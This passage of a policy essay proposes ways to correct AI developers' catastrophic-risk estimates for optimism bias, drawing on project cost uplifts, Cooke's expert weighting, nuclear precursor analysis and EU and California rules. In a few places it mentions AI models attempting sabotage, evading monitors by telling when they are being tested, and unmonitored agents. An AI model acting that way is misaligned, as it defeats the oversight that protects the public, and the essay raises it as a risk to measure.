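The observed failure rate is 15%, compared with the developer's estimate of 5%. Bad luck is unlikely to explain the difference, because a well-calibrated developer would have six or more failures only about 1.4% of the time. But 40 claims are too few to measure the error precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 6% to 30%, so the developer could be almost right or wrong by a factor of six. A regulator might therefore correct only part of the way, as Kahneman and Tversky did in their book-sales example. If it gave the developer's estimate as much weight as the 40 results, the corrected rate would be 10%.

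Such errors compound when a developer multiplies several estimates together, as in Anthropic's misalignment formula. Suppose the developer estimates a 1% chance that a model attempts sabotage, a 2% chance that monitors miss the attempt, and a 5% chance that a missed attempt leads to catastrophe. The product is 1 in 100,000. If each figure should be three times as high, the product is 3% × 6% × 15%, or about 1 in 3,700, 27 times the original. The overall multiplier would be about 1.5 at the low end of the confidence interval and more than 200 at the high end.

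This calculation assumes that all three factors share the same bias and that the 40 claims were separate tests. If a single misjudgement about AI progress caused all six failures, the record provides little evidence about the monitors.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts on AI risk models, similarly suggests checking individual components of a model when nobody can test the whole. It also recommends varying each input to see how much the final figure changes. A regulator could use the results to decide which claims to score first.

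### Weighting experts by their past answers

When a claim can't be tested, developers have to rely on expert judgement, and some experts judge their own uncertainty much better than others. In 1991 the mathematician Roger Cooke published a method for giving these better judges more influence. Each expert answers the questions of interest and also "seed" questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the expert doesn't. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) used past changes in food prices as seed questions to weight experts' forecasts of future ones.

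Experts typically give three values for each question: a low one that they think the answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high one that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert should find 5% of the answers below the low value, 45% on each side of the median within the range, and 5% above the high value. The weight is then:

weight = calibration score × information score

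The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, match those percentages no better than this expert did. The information score is higher for experts who give narrower ranges. Analysts can ignore experts whose calibration score falls below a chosen cutoff.

Suppose two experts answer 20 seed questions. Two of the true answers fall outside the first expert's ranges, one below and one above, which is exactly what good calibration implies, so the first expert's calibration score is 1. Eight fall outside the second expert's ranges, four below and four above, so the second expert's score is 0.006. Even if the second expert's information score is twice as high, the first gets almost 99% of the weight. If the first expert puts the annual risk of some disaster at 1 in 100,000 and the second at 1 in 1,000, a simple average gives about 1 in 2,000, while Cooke's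 weights give about 1 in 46,000. The method can therefore lower a risk estimate as well as raise it.

Twenty questions may be too few to justify such unequal weights. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that an analyst would need 1,546 judgements to detect a difference of 0.1 in calibration. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) shows that a perfectly calibrated expert can get a very low score if the seed questions are related and one shared surprise affects many of them. Questions about AI progress in the same year would have this problem. Critics also object that the weights depend on which seed questions the analyst picks.

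Cooke and Goossens compared the method with simple averaging in 45 studies. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that they scored the results on the same seed questions used to set the weights. A hindcast has the same flaw if it tests an uplift on the projects from which the uplift was calculated.

The method works only if people who do well on the seed questions also do well on the questions about AI risk. This is most plausible for cyberattacks, where experts can draw on decades of incident data. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that biosecurity has no comparable database, so experts must reason about attacks that have never occurred. An expert who predicts laboratory results well may have little idea how many terrorists would attempt an attack.

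### Learning from near misses

American nuclear regulators have long analysed events that could have led to reactor core damage but didn't. A committee that reviewed the 1975 Reactor Safety Study recommended this in 1978, and the Three Mile Island accident the next year increased the pressure to do so. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method.

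Nuclear plant operators must report certain events, which analysts then assess using a risk model of the plant. If something happened to the reactor, such as losing its outside power supply, they calculate the probability that core damage would follow. If a piece of safety equipment was out of order, they calculate how much this raised the probability of core damage over the time it was unavailable. An event generally counts as a precursor if the calculated figure is at least 1 in a million.

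In 2024 the operators filed 165 reports, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Nine of the events in those reports were precursors, and an inspection revealed a tenth. When a reactor at the South Texas plant lost outside power that July, the chance of core damage was about 4 in a million. A failed emergency generator at the Sequoyah plant in 2023 added about 1 in 100,000 to the risk of core damage at one reactor and half that at the other.

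Adding these probabilities gives a rough estimate of how often the accident itself should happen:

estimated frequency = sum of the precursors' probabilities ÷ years of operation

Suppose an AI developer records 30 incidents in two years. It judges that 28 of them each had a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of ending in catastrophe, and that the other two each had a 1 in 10,000 chance. These chances sum to 0.000228 over the two years, which gives an estimated frequency of about 1 in 8,800 a year. If the developer had previously estimated 1 in 100,000 a year, the adjustment would be a factor of about 11.

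The two worst incidents account for 88% of that total. Similarly, two of the 74 nuclear precursors that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission identified between 2015 and 2024 account for about 65% of the combined risk. A developer that missed or failed to report one serious incident could therefore get a figure that is far too low, even if it logged the minor ones carefully. Jackson and colleagues report that AI near misses are poorly documented, and the workshop participants worried that developers publicise successes more than failures.

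Even with a complete log, analysts would have to estimate how likely each incident was to end in catastrophe, which is harder than keeping the log. Nuclear analysts can calculate the chance of core damage because they have a model of each plant and records of how often its parts fail. Nobody has an equivalent model of what might follow when an AI system breaks into an outside network, or when the classifiers against biological weapons are off on one platform for eleven months. If the two serious incidents in the example really had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in catastrophe, the estimated frequency would be about 1 in 1,000 a year instead of 1 in 8,800.

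A developer with no record of catastrophes can compare the number of smaller incidents with the number its risk assessment implied. If the assessment implied one unmonitored AI agent a year and staff found four, the assessment's figure was probably too low, however likely such an agent is to cause a disaster. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) recommends this kind of check wherever a risk estimate also predicts smaller, more common accidents.

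### Allowing for a flawed argument

Ord and colleagues were mainly concerned with a different error. When an expert calculates that a disaster has a 1 in a billion chance, that is the chance if the expert's argument is sound. The argument could be wrong because of a mistaken theory, a model that leaves something out, or a slip in the arithmetic. The full probability is:

risk = chance the argument is sound × stated risk + chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed

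Suppose a developer states a risk of 1 in 100,000, but there is a 2% chance that its argument is wrong, in which case the risk would be 1%. The total risk is 0.98 × 0.00001 + 0.02 × 0.01, or about 1 in 4,800. About 95% of that comes from the second term, so the developer's figure hardly affects the total. If the developer had stated 1 in a billion, the total would still be about 1 in 5,000.

The result depends almost entirely on two numbers that are hard to estimate. The table shows the corrected risk for a stated risk of 1 in 100,000.

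| Chance the argument is flawed | Risk if flawed: 0.1% | Risk if flawed: 1% | Risk if flawed: 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 9,100 |
| 2% | 1 in 34,000 | 1 in 4,800 | 1 in 500 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,200 | 1 in 990 | 1 in 100 |

Retractions and statistical errors in published papers give some evidence of how often arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Many flawed papers escape retraction, so the rate of serious flaws is probably higher. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. None of these figures comes from safety assessments, so a regulator would have to judge how far they apply.

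A particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States is one case that does concern safety. Physicists had calculated that it had a less than 2 in a billion chance per year of producing matter that would destroy the Earth. Their argument took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would mean a 0.3% chance of at least one error. The argument also relied on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth, the Moon or visible stars. Five years after the collider started, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival was weak evidence, because if it had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe that.

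Their corrected calculation put the risk even lower, at under 1 in a trillion. A flaw in a safety argument therefore doesn't mean that the danger is real, so the formula needs a separate estimate of the risk if the argument is flawed. There is almost no evidence for that estimate, and Ord and colleagues accept that people have very little idea what it should be for a particle collider.

They also consider whether uncertainty could just as easily lower the risk as raise it. It could for a stated risk of 30%, but when the stated risk is tiny, almost any alternative is higher. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives the extreme example of Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who had co-written a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider and who spoke of a chance of disaster below 1 in 10⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support such a figure on its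 own.

A developer can reduce the correction by making a second, independent argument. If each argument has a 2% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is 0.04%, and the corrected risk falls from 1 in 4,800 to about 1 in 71,000. This calculation holds only if the arguments are independent. If both assume that AI models are bad at hiding their behaviour, both are flawed if that assumption is wrong.

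Combining this correction with the first one could count the same error twice. The 27-fold adjustment raised the estimate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 3,700, and adding the allowance for a flawed argument raises it to about 1 in 2,200. If the 2% chance that the argument is wrong is also based on the failed claims, the second step partly repeats the first.

### Where corrections fit in a quantitative model

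These corrections need a number to start from, and most developers publish only risk bands. SaferAI, the non-profit that scored developers' frameworks, has built models that produce numbers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the approach, which calculates the expected harm from a type of attack as:

annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

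Some risk models split an attacker's chance of success into the steps the attacker must complete, such as getting into a network and then spreading through it, and multiply the probabilities. Experts estimate how each input would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the experts' ranges into a distribution for the total.

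Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied this to nine kinds of cyberattack. For seven of them, AI as capable as the best systems of the time increased the estimated harm. They advise against basing decisions on the exact figures yet. Nine cybersecurity experts made the estimates for ransomware attacks on small businesses, and language models simulating experts produced those for the other eight kinds. Where the team compared the two sets of estimates, the human experts expected much larger increases in harm, in some cases more than ten times as large.

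The models leave several gaps where a correction could go.

| Part of the model | SaferAI's treatment | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that each step succeeds | Experts' estimates, multiplied together | Recalibrate using trials of people with and without AI help |
| Experts | All count equally | Weight them by their results on seed questions |
| Routes to harm that the model leaves out | Set to zero | Add a probability based on near misses or past flawed arguments |
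| AI systems' abilities | Assumes that tests measure them accurately | Raise them by the amount that past tests fell short |
| Safeguards against misuse | Assumes that attackers get past them | Add the measured chance that they do |

Small errors in the first row compound quickly. If an attack has ten steps and experts give each a 60% chance of success when the true figure is 70%, the estimated chance of the whole attack is too low by a factor of almost five. Correcting the last row would instead lower the estimate. SaferAI's team left safeguards out because determined attackers can currently get around most of them.

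The second row would need new data. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts who disagreed with the group also gave wider ranges, and found that only some did. They note that this measures agreement rather than accuracy, since the whole group could be wrong. They came closer to a seed question in a small experiment, where they secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they gave an expert to review. The expert objected to all three. This suggests that a reviewer can spot bad inputs, but the experiment involved only one person.

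SaferAI's team also plans to publish predictions of how much AI will help attackers in trials before those trials are run, so the predictions can be scored against the results. One of its models already predicts that once AI can solve all the tasks in a particular benchmark, there will be a visible rise in ransomware attacks that both lock a victim's files and threaten to publish them. But this prediction could fail even if the model is right about AI, because criminals change tactics for other reasons too. The Clop gang, once known for such attacks, now increasingly steals data without locking files.

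### The objection that no reference class fits

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can justify a probability of human extinction from AI. Insurers can predict car accidents from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that relates them to large ones. Forecasters of AI risk have tried reference classes such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but these provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

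Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters are guessing when they have neither a reference class nor a theory. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38%, even after months of trying to persuade each other. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that such figures are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the field. One would expect the opposite bias in a developer's estimate of its own risk, so a regulator can't assume that every AI risk estimate needs raising.

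They also point out that forecasters can't use a model to work out how likely that same model is to be mistaken, which counts against the flawed-argument correction. Ord and colleagues can partly answer this by using the error rates of other arguments, but they have no such data on how high the risk is if the argument is flawed.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree. They think people can usefully forecast AI milestones, such as benchmark results, and that forecasting these well is evidence of skill at predicting later milestones. This is a reason to score claims about when models will gain certain abilities. They criticize government policy based on the risk of extinction, but allow that forecasts may help companies make decisions.

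*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the engineers who warned against launching *Challenger* had no large set of trials either, and argues that people must use rough expert probabilities whenever they can't avoid a choice. A developer deciding whether to release a model faces such a choice. If it has already rated the risk "very low" and refuses to correct that rating because it has no reference class, it is still relying on its original guess.

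Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and they expect restrictions on AI development to increase the risk. A reader who commented on their essay replied that because the risk is uncertain, policies should also work if it is high.

The essay puts the burden of proof on people who cite high estimates to justify restricting others' freedom. By the same reasoning, a developer that cites a low estimate to justify exposing others to a risk should have to defend that estimate.

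### Why errors on common events may not carry over

The objection is harder to answer for very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster was better, because events that rare hardly affect the score.

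Claims about rare failures also take far longer to test. In the earlier example, a developer expected 2 failures among 40 claims and had 6. A regulator would need about 200 claims held at 99% confidence, or 2,000 at 99.9%, to get equally strong evidence that the developer had understated its failure rate threefold. For risks of 1 in 100,000, it would need 200,000 claims. Automated tests of a monitor could supply a few thousand results, but predictions about when models will gain new abilities could not.

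A regulator would therefore have to extrapolate from common failures to rare ones, and the result depends heavily on the formula. Both formulas in the table adjust the odds of failure (the chance of failure divided by the chance of success). One multiplies the odds by 3.35, and the other raises them to the power 0.59. Both turn a stated 5% chance of failure into 15%, so they fit the 40 claims equally well.

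| Stated risk | Multiplying the odds | Raising the odds to a power |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 15% |
| 1% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 880 |

With a few hundred claims made at 99% confidence, a regulator could start to see which formula fits better, since one predicts about twice as many failures as the other. But a formula that works at 99% might not hold for risk estimates of 1 in 100,000.

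Rare and common failures can also have different causes. A routine classifier failure might happen because someone chose the wrong setting, and a record of such mistakes would help predict the next one. But a biological attack would involve people searching for any remaining weakness. Sabotage by an AI model might depend on whether the model can tell when it is being tested. If so, monitors could catch every attempt that testers plant and still miss a real one.

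## What would a requirement on AI developers say?

No developer or government has adopted the sample requirement proposed below. It applies lessons from public projects, banks and nuclear plants to AI developers' risk reports. "The body" means an organisation independent of the developers.

1. Every risk report lists the scorable claims it depends on, each with a probability and a date.
2. The body records the claims of all developers and scores them when they fall due.
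3. The body publishes a default bias adjustment for each type of claim and stage of development, and developers apply it.
4. A developer that wants a smaller adjustment must justify it with evidence, which the body checks.
5. The report shows the base estimate and the debiased estimate side by side.
6. The developer uses the debiased estimate when it decides whether to train, use or release a model.
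7. The body revises the defaults every year.

### The reasoning behind each clause

Developers would have to list their claims in advance. Outsiders can't work out how often Anthropic's assumptions fail, for example, without knowing how many it made. The claims must also be precise enough that nobody can dispute afterwards whether they were true. The economist Jason Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, suggests wording forecasts as tightly as prediction-market contracts, with a fixed outcome, deadline and geographical scope. *Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes the main alternative, in which developers state and justify the assumptions behind their tests without giving probabilities. That would help critics find weak assumptions, but it wouldn't let a regulator measure bias.

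**Keeping the record.** *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes finding good projects with valid data as the hardest and slowest part of reference class forecasting. Collecting claims as developers make them is much easier than recovering them years later, as Park found.

Each developer could instead keep its own record, as banks do under the Basel rule. A careful company's estimates would not be adjusted for a careless company's errors, but each company might need years to collect enough results and would be scoring itself. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe wanted a trusted third party to handle shared information. They cited NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which exists because companies hesitated to give data directly to regulators. They also warned against letting one organisation sell services to a developer and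 later audit it.

**Setting the default.** British uplifts shrink as a project advances, and a prediction about a model the developer hasn't trained yet probably also needs a larger correction than one about a model already in use. For claims about rates, such as how often attackers get past a safeguard, the default could be the average measured rate divided by the average predicted rate. The types could follow existing categories of test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' industry body, distinguishes tests of the abilities experts consider most relevant from simulations of a realistic threat.

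Too many categories would leave too few results in each. If ten developers each publish two reports a year with 20 claims per report, the body gets 400 claims a year. Four types and three stages would divide these into 12 groups of about 33, so it would be better to start with two or three types. A single percentage for every claim, like Denmark's fixed uplift, would make the most of scarce data, but it would apply the same adjustment to a routine safeguard test as to a guess about an untrained model.

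**Justifying a reduction.** Edinburgh's tram company cut its uplift by letting staff judge how well they had dealt with their own risks. Flyvbjerg and Budzier wrote that reductions "ought to pass a critical test of objectivity". Under the specimen, a developer could justify a reduction only with scored results, not with descriptions of its precautions. Suppose 15% of all developers' claims made with 95% confidence turn out false, and one developer says its own failure rate is lower. To show this at the usual level of statistical confidence, it would need 19 such claims in a row to turn out true, or 29 out of 30. The body could forbid reductions, but developers would then gain nothing by becoming more accurate.

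**Showing both figures.** Publishing only the debiased estimate would stop readers from focusing on the developer's lower, unadjusted figure, but it would also hide changes in the developer's own judgement. Similarly, anyone who saw only the total estimate for Edinburgh's trams would have missed the cuts to the risk allowance.

Ideally, different staff would produce the two figures. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the European Commission's digital policy department (DG CNECT), lists four responsibilities that developers following the code must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Risk owners could make the base estimate, and assurance staff could apply the adjustment.

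**Using the debiased estimate.** In Britain, an uplift can lower a project's estimated value for money without changing its budget. For an adjustment to affect an AI developer's decisions, the developer would have to set a risk limit in advance and compare the debiased estimate with it. A milder rule would require an outside review when the debiased estimate is high. That may suit an adjustment whose size is still uncertain, but the developer could go ahead whatever the reviewers found.

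**Revising the defaults.** The Treasury still uses a percentage from 2002. An old correction can even push estimates the wrong way, as it would have with banks' more recent default estimates. Workshop participants thought that a fixed schedule wasn't enough and that new evidence, such as a much more capable model or a new kind of attack, should also prompt updates. The body could revise the defaults early in such cases and keep the annual date so that revision doesn't depend on someone deciding it is due.

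### An invented release

Suppose a developer is about to release a model and estimates the annual risk that the model helps a group carry out a catastrophic biological attack. The developer has set a limit of 1 in 50,000 for this risk. All the figures here are invented.

The report lists two claims that can be scored. The developer is 80% sure that outside testers will get past its safeguards in at most 5% of attempts by June, and 80% sure that by September at most 10% of volunteers in a trial will complete a harmless substitute for the laboratory work with the model's help.

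In the body's records, rates measured before release have averaged three times the predicted rates for safeguards and twice the predicted rates for abilities. The developer asks for smaller adjustments to both. Its predictions were right on average in 30 earlier safeguard tests that outsiders scored, which implies a multiplier of 1. The body gives this record the same weight as the industry's and sets the safeguard multiplier at 2. For abilities, the developer says only that it has hired more biologists, so the body keeps the default multiplier of 2.

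| Part of the estimate | Base estimate | Multiplier | Debiased estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capable group tries to use the model | 0.2% | None | 0.2% |
| It gets past the safeguards | 5% | 2 | 10% |
| The model's help leads to a catastrophe | 10% | 2 | 20% |
| Annual risk | 1 in 100,000 | 4 | 1 in 25,000 |

The base estimate is within the limit and the debiased one isn't, so the developer can't release the model yet. It decides to give detailed biology answers only to users it has vetted, and estimates that 10% of dangerous groups would pass the vetting. The developer has no record for this new safeguard claim, so the full default adjustment applies and the 10% becomes 30%. The debiased risk falls to about 1 in 83,000, so the developer releases the model.

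In June the testers get past the safeguards in 8% of attempts, so the claim is false. The measured rate is 1.6 times the predicted rate, compared with an industry average of 3 times, so the result will slightly lower the default at the next revision.

The first row has no adjustment because nobody can test the figure for how many groups will try. If that figure is ten times too low, the final estimate will be too, however carefully the body corrects the other two figures. The report would have to list the parts left uncorrected.

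### Risk bands

For developers that publish only verbal ratings, the equivalent rule would raise the final rating by one band unless the developer's record of accurate claims supports the stated rating. The developer would have to meet the same standard as for a reduction, so a company with no record would always have its rating raised. Under this rule, Anthropic's increase to "low" in August 2026 would have been automatic unless the company had such a record.

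The bands would need numerical limits. Suppose "very low" means below 1 in 50,000, "low" means from 1 in 50,000 up to 1 in 5,000, and the developer may release only models rated "very low". The invented model's base estimate of 1 in 100,000 is "very low", but the rule raises the rating to "low". The developer therefore has to hold the model back, as it did under the numerical version.

But the vetting only cuts the base estimate to 1 in a million, which is still "very low", so the rule still raises it to "low". The developer would therefore have no reason to add the vetting. An extra band for risks below 1 in 500,000 would solve this, because the model would then start in that band and move up only to "very low".

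The rule is also imprecise, because it moves every estimate into the next tenfold band. A fourfold correction would move only about 60% of them, assuming they are spread evenly across the band on a logarithmic scale. That imprecision may be tolerable in a temporary measure, and it gives developers that want a finer correction a reason to publish numbers.

### Company policy, technical standard or law

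| | Company's framework | Technical standard | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could enforce it | The board and, in California, the attorney general | Auditors, and customers who insist on certification | A regulator such as the EU's AI Office |
| What they would see | Full reports inside the company, summaries outside | Whatever the developer shows its auditor | Documents and models the regulator demands |
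| Existing provision that could carry it | Anthropic's review of its past risk reports | International standards on AI risk management | The safety margin in the EU code |

The fastest route would be for a company to add the requirement to its own framework. Anthropic already reviews its past risk reports and publishes safety goals that it promises to grade itself on openly, so it could score its risk claims alongside them. It also commissions an outside check of its procedures about once a year. The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had listed its claims and applied the adjustment, though the policy excludes judging substantive outcomes. Other developers could add the clauses to an example framework that METR (2025) based mainly on the EU code and released for anyone to use.

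California law gives some force to a company's promises about safety. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish and prohibits materially misleading statements about their compliance. The attorney general can seek civil penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). A developer can still remove a clause if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic also handles its legal duties in separate documents, so a clause in its Responsible Scaling Policy might not be enforceable unless it appeared in those too.

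The state would see little beyond summaries. Developers can redact what they publish but must keep the unredacted information for five years, which would at least let an investigator reconstruct a recent claim.

Technical standards could spread one method across the industry. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Frameworks and Standards* that international risk standards expect organisations to justify their risk criteria and connect them to severity and likelihood, which developers' frameworks often leave implicit. But Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most existing AI standards predate general-purpose models. The International Organization for Standardization reviews its standards every five years, which is too slow for the default percentages, so a standard could set the method and leave the percentages to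 the body.

The Frontier Model Forum already publishes shared technical guidance and could move faster, but its members are the companies whose estimates need checking. California's law could give a national or international standard some legal weight, because it requires developers to describe how they incorporate such standards into their frameworks.

Only a law could oblige every large developer to give its claims to the same body. The EU comes closest to having such a law. Its code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, tells developers to consider the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" when they set a safety margin. They must explain the margin to the AI Office and may proceed only if they find the risk acceptable. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far. That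 estimate can be a probability distribution, so the office could already score its accuracy.

The AI Office could therefore issue guidance on how developers should measure their past accuracy, without waiting for new legislation. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order changes (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

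Signing the code is voluntary, however, and a developer can show that it complies with the AI Act in other ways. The code also accepts risk estimates expressed only in words, so the office would need the band rule as well as the numerical one. It would also need staff, and the code's drafters urged the Commission to expand the AI safety unit to 100 people.

The clauses don't all have to take effect at once, because defaults can't be set until developers have made claims and someone has scored them. Developers could start listing claims voluntarily now, and a regulator could make the adjustment compulsory once it had a few hundred results.

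### Proposals that resemble it

Abaluck's proposal is close to the specimen. A government agency or its contractor would run several AI forecasting models with access to each developer's code, training runs and research notes. The models would predict disasters over the next one to twelve months. They would also predict more frequent "validation events", such as benchmark results and minor security incidents, to test whether the models were well calibrated. If the forecast risk of a disaster rose too high, the regulator would step in, most naturally by pausing development until the forecast fell.

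Abaluck's proposal differs mainly in replacing the developer's estimate instead of correcting it. This removes the developer's incentive to skew the estimate, but requires far more access. Any bias in the forecasts would show up as errors on the validation events, and the specimen's third clause could then be used to correct it.

Insurers could also supply the outside figure. In *Dark Speculation* (2025), one group writes detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, and insurance underwriters working independently of them estimate how likely and costly each would be. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that insurers could correct AI developers' optimism because competition has trained them to estimate risks accurately. A premium would then serve as a bias adjustment and raise the developer's costs immediately. But insurers learned to be accurate on risks that produce claims,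 and they have no more records of AI catastrophes than anyone else.

### The case against

The requirement would be expensive because scoring claims takes testers, trials and experts. The workshop's participants worried that AI risk modelling and testing are already short of resources. *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, considers even detailed risk reports with outside review somewhat expensive and complex, and suggests that companies start with pilots. But developers already run many of the necessary tests, so most of the extra cost would come from recording predictions beforehand and paying someone independent to score them. The drafters of the EU code also assumed that its rules on systemic risk would cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

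Confidentiality is a harder problem, because a public list of safeguards and their predicted failure rates could help an attacker choose a target. The workshop's participants favoured sharing general findings with the public and sensitive details only with trusted technical bodies. For the specimen, that could mean publishing each developer's overall accuracy while the body kept the wording of dangerous claims secret. Outsiders would then have to trust the body's scoring. A candid list of doubtful claims could also become evidence in a lawsuit, so participants suggested legal protection for companies that disclose risks in good faith.

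Critics could also object that multiplying a guess by a measured error produces a figure that looks more scientific than it is. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) lists using AI to create a bioweapon among the events whose probability nobody can measure. In the invented release, if each of the two multipliers could be anywhere from 1 to 4, the annual risk could range from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 6,000. The developer should publish that range. But the uncorrected figure of 1 in 100,000 is no more precise, and the evidence on safeguards and abilities suggests it is too low.

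Developers could write a safety case instead of estimating risk numerically. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. For example, a developer might argue that its model can't help build a weapon because the model failed every relevant test, and explain why those tests were adequate. An independent reviewer checks the argument before the developer or a regulator makes a decision. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation use safety cases, partly because accidents between the 1960s and 1980s led people to doubt that following design rules was enough to ensure safety.

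Safety cases are attractive because the developer has to show that the system is safe, and reviewers can challenge the reasoning directly instead of arguing about a multiplier. But Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that critics think they give false assurance. Redwood Research expects that asking researchers to argue for safety would make them less likely to look for evidence of danger, and that companies would produce bad safety cases and proceed anyway. It prefers reports that present the strongest evidence on both sides.

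A safety case may also need a risk estimate. Buhl and colleagues sketch an example in which the developer must show that the annual chance of the system causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below 1 in 10 million. The argument then relies on test results, so a reader may not notice how confident the developer must be in those tests to support such a small number.

Under the sketch, the developer would also state how confident it is in each claim, and the body could score these claims like any others. If claims that a model lacks some ability often turned out false, a regulator could correct for those errors by demanding stronger evidence for the next such claim, such as a second independent test, rather than by multiplying a probability.

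## How could such a requirement fail?

A bias adjustment can fail because developers game it, or because it produces the wrong estimate even when everyone is honest. Gaming is easiest to see with costs because the arithmetic is simple.

### Shaving the base estimate

Suppose a project will cost 300, but its sponsor needs a figure of 200 to win approval. If officials multiply every estimate by 1.3, the sponsor submits 154, which becomes about 200. When the project ends up costing 300, officials find that it cost 1.95 times the estimate and raise the multiplier to 1.95. The sponsor of the next identical project then submits 103, which again becomes about 200.

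| Round | Uplift factor | Sponsor submits | Corrected estimate | True cost | Measured factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 | 154 | 200 | 300 | 1.95 |
| 2 | 1.95 | 103 | 200 | 300 | 2.93 |
| 3 | 2.93 | 68 | 200 | 300 | 4.39 |

The pattern follows a simple rule:

next factor = current factor × (true cost ÷ figure the sponsor needs)

Here the factor grows by half each round, and the corrected estimate stays at 200. A larger factor can't solve the problem, because the sponsor chooses the corrected figure first and then sets the initial estimate to produce it. But officials with cost data would soon notice that estimates for the same kind of project had fallen from 154 to 68 while the cost had not changed.

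If only some sponsors lower their estimates to offset the uplift, the honest sponsors' adjusted estimates end up too high. Suppose ten projects each have a true figure of 300. Nine sponsors honestly estimate 231, which the 1.3 uplift correctly raises to 300, and the tenth submits 154 to get 200. The average measured factor rises to 1.365. When that becomes the new uplift, honest estimates of 231 become 315, which is 5% too high, while the tenth sponsor submits 147 and still gets 200. An honest sponsor whose project is only just worthwhile now has a reason to lower its estimate too.

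The evidence on how often people do this is mixed. German banks gave lower default estimates where the figures determined how much capital they had to hold, but Danish road estimates seem to have become more cautious after the government introduced a fixed uplift.

Under the specimen requirement, an independent body scores developers' claims about safeguards and abilities, so there would be a record if a developer understated the risk in them. A developer could instead lower the parts of its risk estimate that nobody can score. In the invented release, the developer could have put the chance that a capable group would try to use the model at 0.09% instead of 0.2%. The debiased risk would then have been about 1 in 56,000 a year, which is within the limit of 1 in 50,000, so the developer could have released the model without adding safeguards. Nobody would ever check the 0.09% against a measured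 outcome, as they can with a project's cost estimate once the project is finished.

A warning sign would be an unscored figure that falls from one report to the next without new evidence. A total just below the limit is a weaker sign, because honest developers also add safeguards until they get under it. The body could ask outside experts to supply the unscorable figures for every developer, but they know less about who uses a particular model, and any mistake they made would affect all the reports at once.

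### Choosing easy claims

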